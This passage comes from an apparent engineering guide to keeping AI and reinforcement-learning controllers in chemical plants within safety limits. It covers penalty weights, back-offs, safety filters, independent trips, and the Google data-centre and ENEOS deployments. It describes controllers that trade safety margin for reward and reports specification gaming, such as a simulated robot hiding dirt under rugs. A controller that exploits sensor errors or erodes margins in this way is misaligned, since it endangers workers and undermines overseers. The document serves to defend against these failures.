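At w = 600, going one degree above 177 °C gains 400 euros an hour but incurs a penalty of 600, so the optimiser stays at 177 °C. If prices double, the extra degree gains 800 euros an hour and the penalty is still 600, so the optimiser raises the temperature. If the gain shrinks by 50 euros with each further degree, the optimiser stops 4 °C higher, where the gain has fallen to 600. The target is then 181 °C, which is above the safe operating limit, even though nobody has changed the software.

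A linear penalty gives no warning before this happens. The target stays at 177 °C as long as the shadow price is below 600, so the temperature record looks the same whether the shadow price is 100 or 590. A quadratic penalty, w · (T − 177)², is almost zero for the first fraction of a degree, so the optimiser always exceeds 177 °C by some amount. If the value of a degree stays constant, that amount is the shadow price divided by 2w. With w at 200, it is 1 °C before the price rise and 2 °C after it. Wu and Braatz (2024) give the general rule for MPC that the weight on a quadratic penalty would have to be infinite to reproduce the hard constraint exactly, while the weight on a linear penalty need only be larger than the multiplier (the largest multiplier, if there are several constraints).

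The obvious remedy is a very large linear penalty. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. Their controllers minimised electricity use plus a weight times the kelvin-hours spent outside a comfortable temperature range (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour). At the lowest weights, the best solution was not to heat at all, which left the house an average of about 7 °C outside the range over a two-week test, or 2,390 kelvin-hours in total.

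Raising the penalty weight from 100 to 1,000 changed the MPC program's energy use by only 0.7%. Larger weights increased energy use more for the RL policies. One of them, trained with soft actor-critic, used 47% more energy at a weight of 100 than at a weight of 2, while its violations fell from 13 to 4 kelvin-hours. A large penalty can therefore make a learned policy waste energy even as it reduces violations, which gives its owners a reason to lower the penalty again.

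A plant's shadow price depends on how strict its controller is. In the same experiment, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour rose by about two orders of magnitude as the controllers became stricter. Halving the weight changed the controllers' behaviour a great deal between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, but much less above 0.4. Doubling the price of energy has the same effect on the optimum as halving the weight, so an engineer can find out which of these regions any optimiser is in by rerunning it at double and half the current energy prices.

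How quickly a price change affects the plant depends on the controller's design. An optimiser that receives live prices moves its target the same day. A trained policy that doesn't take prices as an input keeps its old behaviour until somebody retrains it. The change in behaviour then appears with the new version and is easy to mistake for an improvement in the training.

The balance also goes wrong when a supplier copies the reward weights from one site to another, because weights that worked at one refinery can amount to a different objective at the next. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, reports that one set of weights cannot express the same trade-off across them, because energy use varies so much with equipment and building type. It therefore scales each reward term by constants that depend on the building type and on how a baseline controller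 performs there.

### An objective that changes after approval

Sometimes the objective's formula itself changes, usually because a supplier updates it or an engineer retunes it. Either change can alter a weight even when the release notes list only better performance.

With online learning, a controller keeps adjusting itself while the plant runs, so such changes are continual. In some designs, an RL program tunes the parameters of an MPC program, including the weights in its cost function and how much each constraint is tightened. A controller can also learn its own back-off, as one for district heating does. There are few published examples from process plants. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme by Zhang and Li in which RL continually updates the model inside a profit-maximising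 MPC program to follow changes such as a catalyst losing activity.

That is a reasonable response to concept drift, but the MPC program also uses the updated model to predict the bed's temperature. If an update increases the reward by lowering the predicted peak, it loosens the temperature constraint in practice, even though the limit is still 177 °C.

Other methods adjust the penalty directly. In Lagrangian RL the penalty weight is a multiplier λ that the program updates from experience:

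new λ = old λ + η · (measured violation − allowed violation)

The step size η sets how fast λ changes, and λ cannot fall below zero. Suppose a version of this method runs online at the reactor with an allowance of 0.5 degree-hours of violation a day, η set to 20, and λ starting at 600 euros per degree-hour. Each day without a violation lowers λ by 10. After twenty such days λ has fallen to 400, the value of a degree, and from the next day the gain from exceeding the limit is larger than the penalty. Violations then push λ up again, and the long-run average violation settles near the allowance, as intended.

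However, a process can stay within a safe operating limit on average and still exceed it at times. Bloor and colleagues note that this framework normally satisfies constraints only in expectation, which is insufficient for most engineering systems.

Setting the allowance to zero stops the penalty from decaying, but λ can then rise until it reaches its cap. This happened in all ten of Liebeskind and colleagues' training runs, because some violations were unavoidable in their house. The penalty's weight therefore ended up at 100, the cap a person had chosen. Their three "hard" controllers all broke the comfort limits, the MPC program by 4.3 kelvin-hours and the two learned policies by 7.5 and 12.7.

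Someone can also change an objective on purpose. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes an attacker who moves set-points, alarm priorities, maintenance dates and optimisation objectives in small steps. Each step is plausible by itself, but together they bring the plant closer to a hazard without a trip or shutdown that anyone would notice.

### How a biased estimate and a smaller back-off combine

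Distribution shift and objective drift can happen in the same plant in the same year, and their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the table, the hot spot temperature is assumed to be normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Soft sensor | Back-off | True average | Time above 180 °C | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 °C | 177 °C | 0.135% | 12 |
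| Reads 1 °C low | 3 °C | 178 °C | 2.3% | 200 |
| Accurate | 2 °C | 178 °C | 2.3% | 200 |
| Reads 1 °C low | 2 °C | 179 °C | 15.9% | 1,390 |

Either change alone multiplies the time above the limit by about 17, to 2.3%. Together they raise it to 15.9%, far more than the 4.4% or so expected from adding the two separate increases, because the tail of a normal distribution thickens quickly towards the middle. A team assessing the soft sensor and a team assessing the optimiser could therefore each correctly report 2.3% for their own part, and neither would report the combined effect. The real figures may be worse, because a hot bed in a steep process responds disproportionately to disturbances, which probably makes the upper tail fatter than a normal curve's.

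One failure can also cause the other. Suppose the soft sensor moves only half as far as the true peak, so a real standard deviation of 1 °C shows as 0.5 °C. An engineer could reasonably cut the back-off to 1.5 °C, with careful documentation, in the belief that it still gives three standard deviations of protection. It actually gives 1.5, and the bed spends 6.7% of its time above the limit.

### What a smaller margin does to the safety system

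The process can exceed its safe operating limit without an accident, and ordinary variation almost never raises the temperature to the 185 °C trip value. Larger upsets, such as a failed coolant pump or a sudden rich feed, cause demands on the safety system, which are occasions when it has to act. When the process is already running hotter, a smaller upset is enough to cause a demand.

Suppose the plant used to need a trip once in ten years and now needs one every year, and that the safety system fails to act 1 time in 100. The accident rate is the demand rate times the probability of failure:

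before: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

after: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

The plant has gone from one accident in a thousand years to one in a hundred, with the safety system in exactly the same condition. (The calculation counts every failed trip as an accident. A relief valve or another layer of protection would lower both figures. The multiplication also becomes unreliable when demands are more frequent than the tests that would reveal a failed system.)

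The tenfold increase is an assumption, and an assessor should ask where such a figure comes from. It depends on how quickly upsets become rarer as they get larger. Losing 2 °C of margin multiplies demands by roughly ten if each extra degree makes an upset about three times rarer, but by only four if each extra degree halves the frequency.

Operators may not notice either change for some time. If demands arrive independently at an average of one a year, there is a 37% chance that the first year passes without one.

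Catalyst life and energy can usefully be priced in the objective, but limits that protect people need to be constraints that the optimiser cannot trade against profit. If the objective included an accident cost of 500 million euros, the increase from 0.001 to 0.01 accidents a year would add 4.5 million euros to the expected annual cost. The extra 2 °C earns about 7 million, so the optimiser would run the bed hotter. That decision would depend on a probability that nobody can measure directly and a price that somebody had to put on injuries and deaths, which is a poor basis for moving a safety limit.

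### The case that none of this is new

On one view, the risk of AI running a plant too close to its limits is an old one that industry already manages well. Plants ran close to their limits long before they used neural networks. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) describes the standard practice, in which companies find the most profitable constrained point and then back off just far enough to stay feasible under uncertainty. Following a moving limit doesn't require advanced software either. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, argues that arrangements of ordinary feedback controllers can handle changing and conflicting constraints, which academics had believed only model-based methods such as MPC could do well. If the optimiser does push the plant too far, an independent trip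 shuts off the feed, whatever the reason.

A fixed back-off on a directly measured temperature protects the plant as well from a neural network's errors as from a spreadsheet's. Running closer to a limit isn't drift if the owners have reduced the plant's variation, decided to use some of the benefit to increase output, and recorded that decision. Koelemij similarly concedes that AI does not change the boundary of safe operation, only how the plant can reach it.

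In a conventional plant, a person chooses the back-off, and changing it normally leaves a record. A learned controller can make many small changes a day to variables that nobody thought to constrain, such as the spare cooling in the reactor. If it works from an estimate, it can also exploit the estimate's errors. The trip reduces the number of accidents per demand, but not the number of demands. Koelemij draws the usual conclusion from process safety, that the system that optimises should never also be the one that protects, and that AI should not be able to alter trip settings or bypass safeguards. That rule is necessary but not enough, because in the calculation above the accident rate rose tenfold with the safety system unchanged.

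People also erode safety margins, as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, work has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and loss of safe performance. Management pushes work away from economic failure and staff push it away from unacceptable workload, so everyday practice moves towards the safety boundary through many small adjustments, each sensible to the person who makes it. Layers of protection hide this movement because breaching one usually has no visible effect. Rasmussen attributed disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl to this movement rather than to a coincidence of independent errors.

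An optimiser moves towards the safety boundary much as Rasmussen's organisations do, but it follows a written formula instead of responding to pressure. It also moves faster and doesn't slow down near the boundary. Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the boundary visible so that people could learn to cope with it. That remedy doesn't work for an optimiser, because when an engineer enters the boundary as a constraint, the optimiser operates right at it. The constraint value must therefore already include the safety margin, and the size of that margin has to be calculated separately.

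The two kinds of migration can also reinforce each other. After a year of higher output and no trips, a manager asked to approve a back-off of 2 °C seems to have good evidence for approving it.

### Evidence from plants and simulators

It is hard to find documented cases of an RL controller in a working process plant compromising a safety limit to increase its reward. This offers little reassurance because few such controllers have run for long, companies have little reason to publish near misses, and most reports give the profit and the number of violations but not the remaining margin. The concern so far is based mainly on how optimisation works, with some support from simulators.

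*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) reports the clearest figures, from tests of controllers on a simulated semi-batch reactor, a vessel that receives feed while the reaction runs.

| Controller | Amount of product | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
| RL with back-offs | 532 | 0.09 |
| RL without back-offs | 680 | 0.44 |

Without back-offs, the controller made 28% more product and was almost five times as likely to break a constraint. The researchers removed the back-offs themselves, so the result shows how much reward a controller can gain by giving up margin, but it doesn't show that a controller will find a way to do so unaided. An MPC program in the same test broke constraints with probability 0.66, so the weakness isn't limited to RL.

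Many failures in the literature have a cause other than trading safety for speed. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained 288 RL agents to control a simulated polymerisation reactor directly, with high penalties for breaking constraints. Only 58 of them finished all 50 test batches, and only 2 of those broke constraints in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two was still slower than a hand-tuned recipe, so these agents had not gained speed by giving up safety. When Brandner and Lucia had RL choose the settings of an expert's recipe instead, the agents finished more than an hour faster than the hand-tuned version and broke no constraints in the tests.

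*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) reports a milder case. Its simulated controller missed some of the electricity grid's requests to shift consumption, even though the reward gave more weight to those requests than to comfort.

In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analysed an RL controller deployed on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. This deployment shows how to tell the two explanations apart.

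| | Rule-based, simulated | RL, simulated | Rule-based, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average run of the heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

On the real network, the RL controller let the supply temperature fall much further short and also cost slightly more to run. If it had been letting supply fall short to save money, it would have cost less. Doing worse on both measures suggests a gap between the simulator and the plant, which is how Lademann and colleagues interpret the result, though the real test lasted only three days.

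The simulated run times are closer to the pattern in Sutton's example. The manufacturer asks for an average run of at least 3 hours, and longer runs reduce wear. The rule-based controller ran the units for 15.6 hours at a time. The RL controller lowered operating cost by 18% but cut runs to 4.4 hours, which is much closer to the manufacturer's minimum but still above it. The reward included a penalty for switching on, but it was evidently too small to preserve the longer runs. Lademann and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and the margin concerned wear rather than safety, but a report that listed only broken limits would not have shown this loss of margin.

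An objective with no term for safety margin can still work well when the constraints are sound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in which an RL controller whose reward counted only energy use ran the cooling plants of two commercial sites. It used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers and met the comfort constraints about as often. The comparison does not show how close to those constraints it ran.

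*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an extreme case in a toy environment. A simulated cleaning robot covered dirt with rugs, scoring 23 on its dirt sensor's reward but 0 on actual cleaning. Similarly, a reactor control policy rewarded on estimated temperature could in principle learn to favour conditions in which the estimate reads low.

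### Questions to put to an objective

An assessor can ask these about any controller, learned or conventional, and should expect answers in numbers.

1. Which term gets worse as the plant approaches the limit, before it crosses it? If there is none, the constraint is the only protection, and its number must already contain the margin.

2. What is the shadow price of each safety-related limit today, and what would it be at the highest product price of the past ten years? Many optimisation programs calculate shadow prices anyway, so the supplier can log them. A penalty of 600 looks different beside a history that reaches 800.

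3. Does "hard constraint" mean a real constraint or a large weight? The supplier should say what the program does when no solution satisfies every constraint, and which limits it gives up first.

4. Does the limit apply at every moment or on average? For an average, the assessor needs the period and the worst single excursion it permits.

5. Does the constraint act on a measurement or an estimate? If it is an estimate, the exceedance calculation should include a plausible bias as well as the planned back-off.

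6. Which useful reserves have no constraint at all? Spare cooling, valve travel, catalyst life and the time operators have to respond are common ones.

7. Who or what can change a weight, a limit, a target or a normalising constant, and what record does the change leave? The answer should cover the supplier's updates and any program that learns online.

8. Where did the extra profit come from? If output rose by 2%, the plant's engineers should be able to say how much came from steadier operation and how much from running hotter.

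## Setting margins and limits that the model cannot move

Engineers have to calculate how much back-off a temperature limit should include before they enter it in the optimiser. This calculation depends on assumptions about the plant that can stop being true, so they also need restrictions outside the controller.

### Choosing the back-off

If the bed's temperature varies according to a normal distribution, no back-off can guarantee that it never exceeds 180 °C, because a normal curve has no upper end. Engineers therefore use a chance constraint, which caps the probability of exceeding the limit. Bloor and colleagues write it as a condition on the plant's state x at every time step t:

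P(x_t is in the permitted region) ≥ 1 − δ_t

Here δ is the accepted probability of being outside the region. Setting it to zero turns the condition back into an absolute limit. For the reactor, the condition is

P(T > 180 °C) ≤ δ

The true peak T is the target, plus the amount β by which the soft sensor reads low, plus a random variation e that averages zero. It exceeds 180 °C whenever e is larger than 180 − target − β. Write q for the value that e exceeds with probability δ. The constraint holds as long as 180 − target − β is at least q, and so

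back-off = q + β

If the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, q is 2.3 °C for δ = 1% and 3.1 °C for δ = 0.1%. Suppose the soft sensor may read up to 1 °C low.

| Accepted time above 180 °C | Hours a year | q | β | Back-off | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 2.3 °C | 1.0 °C | 3.3 °C | 176.7 °C |
| 0.1% | 9 | 3.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 4.1 °C | 175.9 °C |

The reactor's present back-off of 3 °C is too small for either the 1% or the 0.1% level. Each degree of additional back-off costs 400 euros an hour, so lowering the target from 177 °C would cost about 1.1 million euros a year at the 1% level and 3.8 million at the 0.1% level.

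The allowance β should cover the largest bias that could build up before somebody finds it. If ageing catalyst makes the soft sensor drift by 0.1 °C a week, and the plant takes a reference measurement every ten weeks, β is 1 °C. Measuring every five weeks would halve β to 0.5 °C. The half-degree saved is worth about 1.75 million euros a year, which would probably cover the cost of many extra measurements.

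The relevant error for q is the true peak minus the target, calculated from reference measurements taken while the controller is running. Using the soft sensor's residuals alone would miss the error from imperfect control, and the trend on the operator's screen doesn't include the soft sensor's error.

Few plants will have enough of these measurements to estimate a 0.1% quantile directly. With 200 measurements, the most extreme is a one-in-200 event, and estimates for anything rarer depend on the assumed distribution. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, q rises only from 2.3 to 2.6 °C at the 1% level but from 3.1 to 5.1 °C at the 0.1% level. An engineer who quotes a back-off for 0.1% should be able to explain the basis for the assumed tail.

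A chance constraint doesn't specify whether the 88 hours are scattered minutes or one stretch of nearly four days, and it doesn't limit how hot the bed gets in that time. A second, much stricter constraint at a higher temperature would address extreme temperatures. Also, δ covers only the uncertainty included in the model. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertain disturbances and parameters within a known model from doubt about whether the model's structure is right. For the reactor, β is a crude allowance for doubt about the structure.

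### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

A fixed back-off is larger than necessary when the plant runs steadily and too small when it doesn't. A controller could adjust the back-off if each prediction came with an error range. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (Johnson, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this on a simulated crystalliser.

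In a slug-flow crystalliser, air divides a liquid into short slugs that travel along a tube while crystals grow in them. The detailed simulation was too complex for a controller to use, so Johnson and colleagues trained small neural networks to approximate it and built an MPC program around each. Each program was designed to grow large crystals quickly while keeping d90, the diameter that 90% of the crystals stay below, under an upper limit. This was a soft limit, set for quality rather than safety, because very large crystals cause trouble in later processing.

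One network gave a single prediction with no error range. A second method, conformalised quantile regression, added networks that predict a low and a high value for the next measurement, then corrected them on calibration data they had not been trained on. For each calibration point it calculates

score = the larger of (low − actual) and (actual − high)

The score is positive if the actual value fell outside the range. For a 95% range, the method finds the score that 95% of the calibration points do not exceed and moves both ends of the range outwards by that amount. The correction stays fixed from then on.

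The other method, a Bayesian last layer, treats the weights in the network's final layer as uncertain. This gives each prediction a standard deviation, and Johnson and colleagues used a range of two standard deviations either side of the prediction. On fresh test data, the conformal range contained the true value 95.1% of the time, and the Bayesian range did so 96.0% of the time.

Multi-stage MPC uses these ranges to choose the back-off. At each step, the program calculates three possible futures, starting from the high, middle and low predictions. It searches for a first move that keeps d90 within the limit in all three. A wider range therefore keeps the plan further from the limit.

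About 29 minutes after switching on each controller, Johnson and colleagues cut the proportion of crystals in the feed to a tenth, which made d90 much more variable.

| Model in the MPC program | Time steps above the limit | Average violation | Average cost per step (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 31% | 3.7% | −5.28 |
| Conformal range | 8% | 1.0% | −4.25 |
| Bayesian last layer | 32% | 2.4% | −4.88 |

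The percentages in the second column are shares of the time steps in one simulated run per controller, so small differences between them mean little. The plain network predicted accurately, but the MPC program applied the limit to the average prediction, and the real crystals varied around that average. In a second experiment, with 240 data sets of 24 different sizes, training on more data made the plain network's results more consistent but did not reduce its violations.

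The Bayesian method broke the limit as often as the plain network because it had 50,000 training points. With that much data, the uncertainty in the weights had shrunk almost to zero, leaving a constant noise term and so a constant back-off. Its range does widen when the inputs move away from the training data, while the conformal range may not. A plant that expects both rougher operation and new operating regions would benefit from combining elements of both methods.

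The conformal controller scored about a fifth lower than the plain network because of its caution. It also exceeded the limit more often than one might expect from its 95% range, mainly around the change of feed.

The 95% figure holds only while new data resemble the calibration data. If there are 99 calibration scores and the next score comes from the same conditions, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. This is true for any network and any error distribution, provided the old and new scores are interchangeable, which statisticians call exchangeability.

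Concept drift removes that property. Suppose the reactor's soft sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, and calibration adds 1.15 °C to each estimate to get an upper bound that holds 95% of the time. If the catalyst then ages and the soft sensor reads 1 °C low, the bound holds only 59% of the time, because the correction is still based on data from the younger catalyst.

Covariate shift causes a different problem, because the 95% is an average over all conditions. A range could contain the true peak 97.8% of the time in the nine-tenths of hours when the bed is cool, and only 70% of the time in the tenth when it is close to the limit, and still average 95%. If an optimiser then keeps the plant close to the limit, the range will contain the true peak only 70% of the time. Engineers can correct for this by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new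 conditions, if they have such points and the relation between inputs and peak has not also changed.

### Restricting what reinforcement learning can do

Chance-constrained RL trains a policy to maximise expected reward while keeping the probability of a violation below δ at each time step. This is stricter than Lagrangian RL's limit on average violation.

One practical method uses back-off again. The engineers train the policy against a limit of, say, 177 °C, simulate it for a long time, count how often the bed exceeds 180 °C, and adjust the training limit until the count is low enough. In the semi-batch study described earlier, back-offs reduced the probability of violation from 44% to 9%.

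Rare violations make training and testing slow. If 0.1% of batches violate a limit, a thousand simulated batches contain one example on average, which is very little to learn from. If N independent test batches produce no violations, the true probability of a violation could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 batches without a violation, and the result applies only to the simulator.

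Brandner and Lucia avoided some of this difficulty by giving RL fewer things to decide. Their simulated polymerisation reactor follows a recipe with three phases and 14 settings, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how strongly the feedback loop should react, and when to start the next phase. The RL agent picks each setting when the recipe reaches it, based on the reactor's state at that point. Ordinary feedback controllers then hold the temperature from moment to moment.

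The recipe agents broke no constraints in their 50 test batches, while the best of the agents that controlled the reactor directly broke constraints in 1.54% of the recorded states, or about six per batch. Those figures imply roughly 400 states per batch, so the direct agent made several hundred decisions per batch, compared with 14 for the recipe agents. The recipe agents also trained more reliably, and almost all of them reached at least a reasonable policy.

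Fifty batches without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 6%. Like the direct agents, the recipe agents learned the constraints through penalties in the reward. Their advantage comes from the recipe and feedback loops, which experts designed. Brandner and Lucia argue that both should be safe within a range of settings that experts have certified. That range needs the same scrutiny as any other limit. At the packed-bed reactor, an equivalent design would let RL choose the coolant loop's set-point and tuning within tested ranges, but never the position of the coolant valve.

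### Checking each action before it reaches the plant

A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant. It predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces the action if the result is unacceptable. The filter works with any controller, including a policy that nobody can interpret, because all it needs from the controller is the proposed action.

A control barrier function gives a simple rule for such a filter. It is a quantity that stays positive while the plant is within its limit, such as the reactor's margin h = 180 − T, together with a restriction on how fast it may fall:

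h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) · h now

With γ = 0.3, each step can use at most 30% of the remaining margin, so the bed temperature can approach 180 °C only more and more slowly and can't exceed it.

Suppose the estimate is 177 °C and each step lasts five minutes. The margin is 3 °C, so the next margin must be at least 2.1 °C, which means a peak of no more than 177.9 °C. The filter's model predicts that a feed increase already under way will add 0.4 °C, and that each extra degree of coolant temperature will add 0.8 °C within the step. The RL policy proposes warming the coolant by 1.5 °C:

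177 + 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 178.6 °C

This is too hot, so the filter substitutes the nearest acceptable move, 0.6 °C of warming, which gives a predicted peak of 177.9 °C.

That calculation treats the estimate and the model as exact. If the estimate could be up to 1 °C low and the prediction up to 0.5 °C low, then in the worst case the bed is already at 178 °C, the true margin is 2 °C, and the step may use only 0.6 °C of it. The feed increase and the prediction error could together use 0.9 °C. The filter must therefore lower the coolant temperature by about 0.4 °C, although the policy's action would have raised it.

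The guarantee holds only if those two error bounds are correct. If the temperature is always 0.5 °C higher than predicted and the filter doesn't allow for this, the margin can settle at −0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 °C above the limit, even with a perfect estimate. The bounds also have to hold at every step. A 95% prediction range is not enough, because it would miss about 14 of the 288 five-minute steps in a day. Engineers need a bound on the model's worst error over the whole operating region, including old catalyst and fouled coolant channels, and they need to revise it when the plant changes.

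A one-step rule can also become impossible to satisfy with any permitted action. For example, if the coolant temperature can fall by at most 2 °C per step, that drop lowers the peak temperature by at most 1.6 °C, which is too little once the reaction is adding 2 °C per step.

A predictive safety filter deals with this by looking further ahead. Before it passes an action, it searches for a backup plan, a sequence of later moves that would keep the bed within its limits and bring it to a state where a simple controller can hold it. If it finds one, it passes the action and stores the plan. If it doesn't, it searches for the action closest to the proposed one that does have a backup plan, and if that fails too, it carries out the plan it stored last time. This works only if the backup plan allows for model error along its whole length, the simple controller really can hold the final state, and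 the search finishes before the next move is due.

The filter and the controller should use different models where possible. If both rely on the same soft sensor, a biased estimate that leads the controller to a dangerous action also causes the filter to classify that action as safe. A rough heat balance with a wide error bound may be a better basis for the filter than a more accurate neural network.

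### Clamps, rate limits and fallback control

A clamp is a fixed minimum or maximum for a set-point, and a rate limit restricts how fast the set-point can move. Neither involves prediction. Both belong in the plant's basic control system, where the AI has no permission to change them.

In the simple heat balance used earlier, coolant at 167 °C gives a hot spot of 177 °C, and coolant at 168 °C gives 179.8 °C. With the present catalyst, a clamp at 168 °C would therefore keep the bed below its safe operating limit whatever the AI requests. If a new batch is 10% more active, coolant at 168 °C has no steady solution in the same balance and the bed runs away. Concept drift thus affects a fixed clamp as much as a neural network, but the clamp is easy to find and check. Engineers should set it for the most active catalyst they expect, using a full simulation, and recalculate it at each catalyst change.

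A rate limit gives people and other systems time to react. Without one, a faulty policy could raise the coolant set-point by several degrees in a single move. If the limit is 0.5 °C every ten minutes, the set-point takes more than twenty minutes to rise by the degree or so that warms the bed from 177 to 180 °C. The limit should apply mainly to warming, because a symmetrical limit would also slow the cooling that the bed needs in an upset.

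Fallback control takes over when operators or an automatic check switch the AI off. For the reactor, it could be the existing coolant loop with a set-point low enough to be safe for any catalyst in use. Switching over must not disturb the plant, so the fallback should start from the coolant's present temperature and move gradually to its own set-point. Operators also need to use the fallback from time to time so that they can find its faults before an emergency.

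### Protection that the optimiser cannot reach

The safety instrumented system sits beyond these limits and trips the reactor at 185 °C. The rule that an optimiser should never also be the protector comes from how process safety engineers treat failure. In an opinion article on AI in hazardous plants, Koelemij writes that people working on AI safety mostly try to make the system trustworthy. Process safety engineers, by his account, assume that every operator, controller, sensor and program will eventually be wrong, and they check whether the plant stays safe when that happens.

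If the optimiser also handled protection, one fault could both cause a dangerous condition and prevent the response to it. For example, a corrupted estimate would make it overheat the bed and also stop it from triggering a trip. Koelemij therefore wants protection that is deterministic, independently validated and architecturally separate from anything adaptive. He thinks the risk comes more from what an AI system has authority to change than from how capable it is.

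A learned model might recognise a developing runaway earlier than a fixed trip would. Engineers could let the model request an early shutdown and still keep the trip separate, as long as the model cannot delay or block it. False alarms would reduce production, but they would not weaken the protection.

Separation has to include the sensors. A trip that acts on the soft sensor's estimate is not independent of the controller, even if it runs on its own hardware. Separate thermocouples avoid this dependence, but the hot spot can lie between them. If the nearest one can read 2 °C below the peak, a trip set at 185 °C may not act until the bed reaches 187 °C, so engineers have to allow for this difference when they choose the trip value.

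Back-off costs money every hour, while a clamp or a trip costs almost nothing until it acts. This is a reason to size the back-off for ordinary variation and leave rare upsets to the outer layers, but relying on the trip more often creates more chances for it to fail. Engineers can also allow for the same error more than once. If the back-off, the filter and the clamp each include 1 °C for the soft sensor's bias, and these allowances add together, the plant runs 2 °C cooler than it needs to and loses about 7 million euros a year. Losses that large give managers a good reason to cut margins, and they may cut the wrong one. Recording which error each margin covers makes that less likely.

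### Limits at Google's data centres

Two early deployments of AI control show which limits their owners chose. In Google's data centres, an AI system recommended cooling settings to operators from 2016, and by 2018 a new version was controlling the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how possible actions would affect temperature and energy use, and chose the action that used the least energy within its safety constraints.

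Google listed eight safeguards. The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the on-site control system then checked it against its own constraints. Google monitored continuously for violations. If one occurred, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer was smoothed to avoid sudden changes in the plant. The cloud software and the site stayed in constant communication. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time.

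The second check matters most here because it ran outside the AI software, so a fault in the cloud could not remove it. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some possible savings. Even so, the improvement over past performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Doing so would deliberately reduce the margin, but the energy savings alone would not show how much margin was left.

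It is unclear whether the system still acts directly. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported in January that the system recommends changes for operators to review and implement. That sounds like the 2016 version and may be out of date. Google's current sustainability page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, reports that its data centres used 9% more energy than their computing equipment alone in 2025, but it does not mention AI control of cooling. The savings are also a poor guide to what another site could expect. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable.

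Other operators have also optimised within fixed limits. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to adjust the airflow set-point while the permitted range of temperature and humidity stays the same.

### Limits at the ENEOS Materials plant

The second deployment is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not managed this. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa trained an RL program on a simulator of the column. In January and February 2022, the program ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. In March 2023, after almost a year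 of further testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the program and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

The program has been in routine use for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global. Before the program controlled anything, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. Since then it has worked within rule-based limits, with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic actions that block or stop unsafe operation) still active. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier" and advised against replacing conventional controllers where they already work well.

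Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say the program keeps the level within 5% of its target, and that they can stop it and return to normal operation. But during the 35-day run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Before the AI takes over, a plant can state in writing whether operators are allowed to stop it. Manual control may also become a weaker fallback over time, because operators now rarely practise it.

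Yokogawa presents the long run as evidence that the program tolerates changes in the plant. The program coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and with daily changes in the feed. The 2023 announcement adds that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But the later case study describes a new version of the model, refined with plant data, that went into service in April 2022 after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or "the same model" in the announcement may include the new version. If engineers revised the model at the same time as the plant, its later success is weaker evidence that an unchanged model can handle distribution shift. None of the three accounts reports how often the program reached its limits or an interlock had to act, which would be the best evidence of how much the plant relies on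 those limits and interlocks.

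## Monitoring the model's data and predictions

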